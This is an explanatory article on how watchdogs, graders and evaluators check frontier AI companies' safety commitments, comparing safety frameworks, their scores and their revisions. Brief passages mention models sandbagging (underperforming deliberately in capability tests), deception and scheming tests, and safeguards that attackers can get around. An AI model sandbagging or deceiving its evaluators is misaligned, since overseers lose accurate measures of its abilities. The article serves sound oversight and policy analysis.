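# How independent watchdogs and think tanks scrutinise the safety commitments of frontier AI companies

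## What the companies promised and who checks it

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test new models for abilities that pose severe risks, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add protections or hold a model back if the tests go badly. At first no law required these promises, and the companies wrote them, ran the tests and judged the results themselves.

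Outside organisations check the companies' promises. Some campaign groups look for broken promises, while other organisations grade the companies against one another, test the models, or work on the rules and methods for checking. How much they can establish depends partly on the wording of the promise, since nobody can show that a company broke a vague one, and partly on how much of the company's own evidence they can see.

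### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law did not require. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has eight points. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to set up prizes or bounties for outsiders who report flaws, and to guard the weights of unreleased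 models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The remaining points cover marking AI-generated sound and images, publishing a report with each significant new model, researching harms such as bias, and using AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can check some of these points far more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. But the pledge on weights includes limiting access to employees whose jobs require it, and only someone inside the company, or with legal power over it, could tell whether that happened. Even in the public reports, companies promised to include the results of dangerous-capability tests only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

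Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than "any currently released models", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. It is unclear whether "currently" means July 2023, which would cover most flagship models since then, or the time of each new release, which would let a company ship the second-best model in the world without having to report on it. Nobody was responsible for settling such questions. Fortune (2023) noted on the day the commitments were announced that some of them called for third-party oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

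Meanwhile, companies began to make a more specific kind of promise, the safety framework. This is a published policy on severe risks that sets out what a company will test for and how it will respond. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

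OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Governments then took up the idea, and at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. They were all seven companies from the White House list, plus xAI and IBM from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded that only three of the sixteen already had a detailed policy. Each signatory promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February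 2025. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February, days before that summit, bringing the total to twenty.

The Seoul text goes further than the White House list. Signatories commit to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe what they will do when a model meets one. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to report publicly on how they implement these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree. The definitions state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which matters to anyone who wants to check compliance.

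Two clauses loosen the commitments. One lets a company change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The other requires it to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its risks and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The text also set no penalty for breaking the commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a July 2025 exchange in which a member of the British parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories keep their word. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them to honour their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussion with the major developers. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

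Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still decides how strict most of its framework is, but breaking it now violates state law.

### Inside a safety framework

The second version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The general design is common, though. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine use capability thresholds, all twelve include protections around deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

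OpenAI starts by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for an area of capability only if it can trace a plausible path to such harm, can measure the relevant ability, and judges that the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI lists others, including nuclear and radiological weapons, for further study without setting thresholds for them.

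OpenAI evaluates its models during development and before release, aiming to measure their full capabilities. This is difficult because a model may perform worse in tests than in use, and may even do so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it will either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,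 or can carry out the whole cycle of engineering or synthesising a biological threat with no human involved. Some thresholds are more quantitative. One of the two tests for Critical in self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI must have security controls against theft and protections against misuse in place before anyone outside the company gets access. For a High model in cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

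The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives leadership the final decision, which a committee of the board oversees. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is looser wording than the framework's.

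Suppose a company with a policy like OpenAI's has finished a model, Heron, and wants to know whether it reaches the High threshold in biology. The company recruits forty people with basic scientific training and no laboratory experience, and sets them a harmless exercise that resembles one stage of making a pathogen. Twenty work with Heron and twenty with an ordinary search engine. Nine of the Heron group (45%) finish, compared with four of the search engine group (20%). The company must now make a threshold decision, which is a judgement about whether Heron has reached the threshold.

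With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide about 18% of the time even if Heron made no difference (two-sided Fisher's exact test), so a manager who wants to ship can call the result inconclusive. If the company had recruited eighty people and seen the same percentages, the figure would be about 3%. The company chose the size of the experiment, and a small one favours release if the company treats an uncertain result as a pass.

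The framework's baseline is the tools of 2021, but the control group used today's search engine, which may supply AI-written answers, so the true gap may be wider than 25 points. The result also depends on which version of Heron the volunteers used. If it was the public version, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, some of them will have lost hours to refusals that a skilled attacker could get around. Somebody must also decide whether help with a single stage is "meaningful" and whether it "enables" a novice to make a weapon that has many stages, and a biologist and a product manager could honestly disagree about that after reading the same table.

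If the advisory group recommends treating Heron as High and the leadership refuses, the framework allows Heron to be released without the High safeguards, because leadership has the last word. If the leadership agrees, someone must still judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI's standard requires. A company can also act as if a threshold had been reached without deciding that it has. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. The 2025 framework gives instructions for a model that reaches the threshold, so it was up to OpenAI to decide how to treat one that might have reached it.

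### The groups that check

Watchdogs monitor the companies and publicise alleged breaches of their promises. The Midas Project, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project do this, and they also lobby and take legal action. They don't need the companies' permission, and their power comes mostly from publicity. Graders such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI score the companies on a common scale, so readers can see when one company does something another claims is impractical. The scores depend heavily on which criteria the graders choose and how they weight them.

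Evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its claims about risk, usually under an agreement with the company. METR and Apollo Research are the main nonprofit examples. Policy institutes such as GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and AVERI study the frameworks, draft rules and work out how an audit of an AI company might work. The two groups' work overlaps, since METR also compares written policies and AVERI has run a test of its own.

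| Group | Main work | Origins, funders and ties to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Tracks changes to company policies and campaigns over alleged breaches | US nonprofit; Tyler Johnston founded it in 2024 |
| Encode | Campaigns for AI legislation and intervenes in legal disputes | Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as a youth organisation, Encode Justice |
| Tech Oversight Project | Campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies | Began in 2022; the Omidyar Network was an early funder |
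| Future of Life Institute | Grades companies in its AI Safety Index | Began in 2014; Elon Musk, an early donor, later founded xAI, which it grades; Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, made a large gift in 2021 |
| SaferAI | Rates how companies manage risk | French nonprofit; Siméon Campos founded it |
| METR | Tests AI agents and reviews companies' risk claims | Independent since 2023; funded by donations, with free model use from the companies it assesses |
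| Apollo Research | Tests models for deception and scheming | Began in 2023; Open Philanthropy was an early funder; has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release |
| GovAI | Research on AI policy, including safety frameworks | Began at Oxford in 2018, independent since 2021; Open Philanthropy has been a major funder; its founder, Allan Dafoe, later joined Google DeepMind |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advises the British government on extreme risks | Independent British think tank |
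| AVERI | Develops standards and methods for auditing AI companies | Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 |

METR's funding matters because so many of the other checks in this field rely on its work. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a philanthropic fund housed at TED, the conference organisation. On 14 August 2026, METR reported around $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months.

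That figure is METR's own. CNBC (2026) repeated it alongside the $13.6 million in contributions that METR declared to the US tax authority for 2024. The comparison suggests that METR's funding is growing, but it doesn't show a fivefold rise in annual income. A commitment is money that a donor has promised and may pay over several years, while the tax filing covers a single year's contributions. METR still had fewer than fifty full-time staff, by CNBC's count from the group's website.

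METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names its donors, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to their models, and METR describes this access as significant. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It still receives free access to models, and an evaluator without that access would have little to evaluate. This is one reason the argument over who should pay for this work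 has not settled whether evaluators are independent.

### Four levels of access

What these groups can find out depends on what they can see, and Heron is a useful guide to the difference.

Most scrutiny rests on public documents: the frameworks, their successive versions, and the system cards in which companies report their tests and safeguards when they release a model. Anyone can examine these, and companies can't stop them. This works well for finding missing reports, deleted promises and undefined thresholds. METR found from the texts alone that only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, but a reader can't tell from the texts whether those seven companies do so. If Heron's system card gave the 45% and the 20% along with its conclusion that the model is not High, a careful reader could object to the size of the groups.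 If the card gave only the conclusion, the reader could not assess the evidence for it.

Outsiders can use a questionnaire to ask about things the company has not chosen to publish. Graders send them to companies, and evaluators use them too. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) covers an "assurance checklist" that METR had OpenAI answer that summer. In Heron's case, the obvious question is whether the volunteers used a version that refuses dangerous requests. The company can decline to reply, and if it does reply, the outsider usually has to take its word. Still, a written answer has some value even when nobody can verify it straight away, because it commits the company to a statement that a later leak or lawsuit could contradict.

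Companies agree to inside access much less often. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw nonpublic information, such as how the companies use those models in their own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the arrangement. A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. With this access, an evaluator could rerun the Heron experiment with the refusals removed, or ask the scientists why they stopped at forty volunteers.

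A drawback of outside review is that the company helps set the terms. Anthropic's policy covers how the company selects outside reviewers, what they see and when, and what it may remove before publication. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. This moves some control away from management but keeps it within Anthropic's own structure. Evaluators also agree to secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename.

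Evaluators worry that a company that sees their test questions will train its model on them, while companies worry about exposing their model's weights. AVERI has tried to design tests that address both concerns. In a 2026 pilot with Google, it tested the Gemini model on prompts that Google could not see, without seeing the weights itself. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, then gave Google a confidential report. The pilot showed that such a test can be run, but it produced no safety score for Gemini and gave the public no new information about the model's safety.

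Only a legal order can compel a company to hand over material it would rather keep private. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. Regulators and legislative committees can issue subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or to testify. An outsider might learn this way that Heron's advisory group had recommended the High safeguards and that the leadership had overruled it. No system card would include that fact, and an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might be unable to publish it. But a court orders the release only of documents relevant to the dispute, and a judge can keep them sealed. Heron could also have been on the market for years before anyone outside the company learned of the recommendation.

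## Grading the written policies and tracking how they change

The twelve published frameworks total more than a hundred pages, and a small team with no special access can read all of them. SaferAI grades the frameworks, METR catalogues them without grading, and the Midas Project tracks changes to them.

The idea of grading frameworks goes back to 2024, when Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI published a rubric for grading a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria. They did not apply it to any company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies' frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, using much more specific criteria. They argue that a broad criterion like "robustness" leaves open what a company would have to do to satisfy it.

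### How SaferAI builds a score

Aviation, nuclear power and banking have managed the risk of disaster for decades. Stelling and colleagues adapted practices from these industries into 65 criteria and grouped them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, how it would discover unfamiliar ones, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
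- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would warn it that a model is too dangerous or its protections too weak.
- Risk treatment covers the protections, from security against theft to evidence that a model will not act against its developer's wishes.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge or audit them.

Each criterion comes with a checklist. To score a company's risk tolerance, for example, an assessor looks for a clear statement of the most risk the company will accept in each area, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The assessor then chooses one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 25% means the company has given limited information, and 50% means it has given a decent amount but left important gaps. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score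 higher than hedged ones, such as "we may consider".

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The twelve companies received 780 scores in total. SaferAI published each score with the passages it relied on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes a score can see which sentences are at issue.

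One of the criteria concerns halting. SaferAI looks for a commitment to pause development or deployment if the company can't show that its protections are strong enough. This criterion makes up 20% of a group about putting the company's risk tolerance into practice. The group makes up 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which makes up 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

A perfect halting policy would therefore add 3.25 percentage points to a company's total. The highest score was 50%, worth about 1.6 points, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each received. Google DeepMind scored 10%, worth about 0.3 points. OpenAI commits to halting development at its Critical thresholds but does not cover withdrawing a model that is already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI's 50% looks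 generous given SaferAI's rule about hedged wording, which suggests that detailed criteria still leave room for judgement.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. A company can earn up to 5 points for covering the dangers researchers have already described, more than it can earn for committing to stop. Someone who thinks the willingness to stop is the whole point of a framework would weight the two differently and could get a different ranking.

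### What the grades show

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had an obvious conflict of interest as a grader because it had helped to write the framework that came third, from G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and the published reasoning lets readers check whether G42 got favourable treatment.

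The totals are low partly because SaferAI measured a young industry against practices that older ones took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, so a score of 34% isn't a failing grade. Small differences between companies don't mean much. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that uses a broader range of evidence, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

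Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on all 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. They took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and applied the usual weights. This hypothetical company would have Amazon's detailed security measures, G42's management risk committee and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, each of which earned 90%.

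It is unclear whether companies would keep all these commitments if they were at the frontier. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious policies because they are under less pressure to carry them out. For example, it is easier for a company to promise to halt if it is unlikely to build a model that would trigger the promise.

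The gap between the median (20%) and the best existing practice (75%) is widest in governance. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but most AI companies haven't adopted them, or at least haven't said so in their frameworks. In risk analysis and evaluation, the best existing practice reaches only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may lack the methods for this work, since nobody has an established way to measure the risk from a frontier model. If they are right, public pressure could improve governance fairly quickly, while better risk analysis would have to wait for research.

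Their most important conclusion, which doesn't depend on the weights, is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide and to determine afterwards whether it has kept its word. Most of the companies define thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

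Suppose Heron's developer had promised to add protections if the model gave novices meaningful uplift, and then decided that a 25-point gap between the two groups was not meaningful. A critic could call this a bad decision, but would struggle to show that the company had broken its promise.

Some companies also measure danger against what their competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model as dangerous as one already on the market might not reach it. With wording like this, the standard can fall when another company releases a dangerous model, without any edit to the policy.

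Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible language has its uses. A company that is still learning to manage these risks may be right to keep its options open, and a rigid early rule could turn out to be a bad one. But flexible language may also make it hard for outsiders to hold the company to its framework. California's SB 53 relies on frameworks to hold companies to their commitments, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

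### Cataloguing policies and chasing deadlines

METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies without grading them. It records which of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements. Under each element, it quotes the companies' policies side by side, along with the relevant passages from SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

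The quotations show that companies with similar-sounding thresholds are measuring different things. In biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold in version 2.2 of its policy concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, while G42's concerns someone with only introductory experience of biology. Results from the same forty volunteers could therefore put Heron over one company's threshold but provide little evidence about whether it crosses another's.

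A yes-or-no record leaves out how strong a commitment is. The table below shows SaferAI's scores alongside METR's record of which frameworks contain conditions for halting.

| Company | SaferAI total | SaferAI score for halting | METR: halting deployment | METR: halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
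| Meta | 21% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | No | No |

METR lists Google DeepMind as having conditions for halting both development and deployment, yet SaferAI gave it only 10%. xAI shares SaferAI's top score despite having no condition for halting development, because SaferAI gives credit for a commitment to pause either development or deployment. Reading only one of these columns could mislead a reader about either company.

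METR also keeps an index of the frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR warns that inclusion in the index is not an endorsement.

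The Midas Project took a more adversarial approach to the Seoul commitments. Its tracker graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had delivered what they promised by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days later. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

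A deadline is one of the few promises in this field that outsiders can easily check, but the grades also involved judgements about quality. Meta was among the ten companies even though it had published a framework a week before the deadline. The Midas Project also criticised the risk thresholds of companies that had published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

xAI's case was simpler. In February 2025 it published a draft that the Midas Project later described as largely placeholders. It then gave itself until 10 May to publish a final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the Midas Project's finding that this date had passed without one. The finished framework appeared in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Bad publicity was the only direct cost.

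### Comparing one version with the next

A company can change its framework after publishing it, although the Seoul signatories must explain any changes publicly. Anyone comparing two versions therefore has to work out whether the company now promises less and whether it has said why.

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, an online dashboard that logs changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them, with a written analysis of each case. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the group's own account of its findings, sorting the cases into companies evading their rules, ignoring them and changing them. The first two kinds of case involve particular models and need evidence from beyond the policies, but a rule change can be shown by comparing the old and new texts, as long as somebody has kept the old one.

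Most changes are small. Stelling and colleagues caught several because, during their study, xAI replaced its February draft framework with its August version and Google DeepMind updated its framework from version 2.0 to version 3.0.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI, testing of safeguards by outsiders | A commitment to outside testing | No such commitment |
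| Google DeepMind, speeding up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, updating the safety argument for a model | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

A change of a few words made Google DeepMind's research threshold harder for outsiders to check. Under the earlier wording, an outsider who knew how quickly Google was making progress could compare that pace with a fixed period and look for something like a doubling. The later wording gives no figure or dates. If "historical rates" come to include recent years in which AI had already sped up the work, a model would also have to do more to count as accelerating it.

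In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose, a provision the previous version did not have. But Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four areas SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. A tracker that records only weakened wording would give an unfair picture of this kind of framework.

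OpenAI has also dropped a promise from its Preparedness Framework. The first version included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, and OpenAI admitted there that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Version 2 has no equivalent, and SaferAI gave it 0% for identifying unknown risks. Meta's changes are harder to trace to specific wording, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers listed it alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

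Stelling and colleagues accept that a company can weaken its written policy in good faith. It may have learned that its original commitment was badly designed, or may have improved its internal practice while simplifying the public text. They criticise xAI and Google DeepMind for not clearly justifying their changes, which leaves outsiders unable to tell a correction from a retreat. They recommend that companies publish a log of each change with its reasons. A company that loosens a rule shortly before releasing a model also invites suspicion that it did so because of that model.

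### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic made the most important change so far in February 2026, and explained why. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause training of more capable models even if other companies did not. The earlier policy had publicly committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Under that policy, Anthropic could also withdraw a model already in use as a last resort.

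The promise that Version 3.0 removed was less absolute than it sounded, because Version 2.2 allowed an exception. If a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. To do so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk publicly and press the US government to act.

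SaferAI's study covers version 2.2, but the worked example suggests how the change would affect a score. If Anthropic lost all its credit for halting and nothing else changed, its total would fall by about 1.6 points, from 34% to 33%. Someone who followed only the totals could miss the loss of the policy's central promise, which is a good reason to read successive versions as well as grade them.

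Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive slowdown, so everyone involved had a reason to hope it hadn't. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also defended the change, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

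These reasons point to different remedies. Karnofsky is concerned about whether threshold decisions are honest, and Heron shows why that concern is plausible. If a High rating would stop the company's work for six months, a manager has a strong incentive to accept forty volunteers and an inconclusive result. Dropping the pause reduces that temptation, but the company could keep the pause and reduce the temptation by giving the decision to an outsider. Kaplan's concern would remain even if an outsider made every threshold decision perfectly, because Anthropic would still stop while its competitors carried on. Only a rule that also bound the competitors would address that.

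Gallagher accepts much of this diagnosis. She writes that the policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, and she does not think the requirements were wrong. She objects to a system in which the company that profits from a release also writes the standard and judges its own compliance. She wants an independent body to write the standards, much as American companies follow accounting rules they did not write.

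Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the outcome in July 2024, writing that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that frontier development depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that started out motivated mainly by safety would have to act to maximise profit, or lose the money it needs to stay at the frontier.

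Nineteen months later, the prediction had come true for the pause commitment, though Anthropic still had a policy and kept revising it. The evidence for their explanation is weaker. Kaplan's remark about rivals fits it well, but in Gallagher's reporting neither he nor Karnofsky said that investors had demanded the change. Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy and see that a promise was removed, but they have to rely on the company's account of why.

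Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic credit for that account. They contrast its extensive public reasoning with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind, and treat it as proof that a company can be open about changing its policy. Anthropic did what the Seoul commitments required, but those commitments offer little protection, since a company can remove its strongest promise and still comply by publishing its reasons.

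### A second policy for the law

Anthropic had already made another change that was easier to overlook. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, which it had endorsed.

Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, and writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. Stelling and colleagues made a similar judgement when choosing which of two Anthropic documents to grade. They chose version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

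According to Gallagher, Anthropic's detailed commitments are voluntary, while the ones California can enforce are vague and discretionary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the Compliance Framework, because complying with it is easy. Comparing two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not reveal this, since the legally important text is in a different document.

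The law encourages this kind of drafting. If a company can be fined for violating its own framework, every specific promise in it is a possible liability, and the company's lawyers will prefer fewer of them, even if the company intends to keep all its voluntary promises. Gallagher fears that other developers, which have the same incentive, will follow Anthropic's example.

### Conduct behind the text

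SaferAI's first set of ratings, in October 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including research papers and system cards. Stelling and colleagues limited the later study to the frameworks because larger companies publish more, which could raise their scores, and because a paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended testing for unfamiliar dangers, but without a commitment in its framework, an assessor can't tell whether it still does this. The narrower approach makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the ratings a less complete measure of what the companies actually do.

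A company with careful internal practices but a short framework will score badly, while a company that writes commitments and later ignores them can score well. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to report publicly on risks. But Stelling and colleagues had to look beyond the framework to learn that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite having promised to share its evaluation results.

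A company may do everything its policy says and still do it badly. SaferAI checks whether a company has set thresholds, but a company could earn that credit with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model. A commitment to hire outside auditors earns marks even if the auditors lack expertise or independence. To judge the quality of the work, an assessor would need internal documents and test results, or the sort of access METR has had when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

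OpenAI received the highest mark, 90%, for describing how it would draw out a model's full abilities. Heron's developer could copy that passage, earn the same score, and still give its volunteers the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests.

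## Scoring what companies disclose and do

To judge what a company has done, graders check its product policies, its answers to their questions, news coverage and reports on its models, as well as its framework. Companies write much of this material themselves, so a low score can mean that a company neglected something or that it did the work but didn't disclose it.

### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

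Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House also changed the scope in September 2023 to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so a company can't avoid its commitments by staying slightly behind its rivals.

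The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each drawn from the original text. For the pledge to guard model weights, for example, they checked whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. A company scored 1 if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

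Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Their disagreement on almost a quarter of these yes-or-no questions suggests that the promises need a lot of interpretation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

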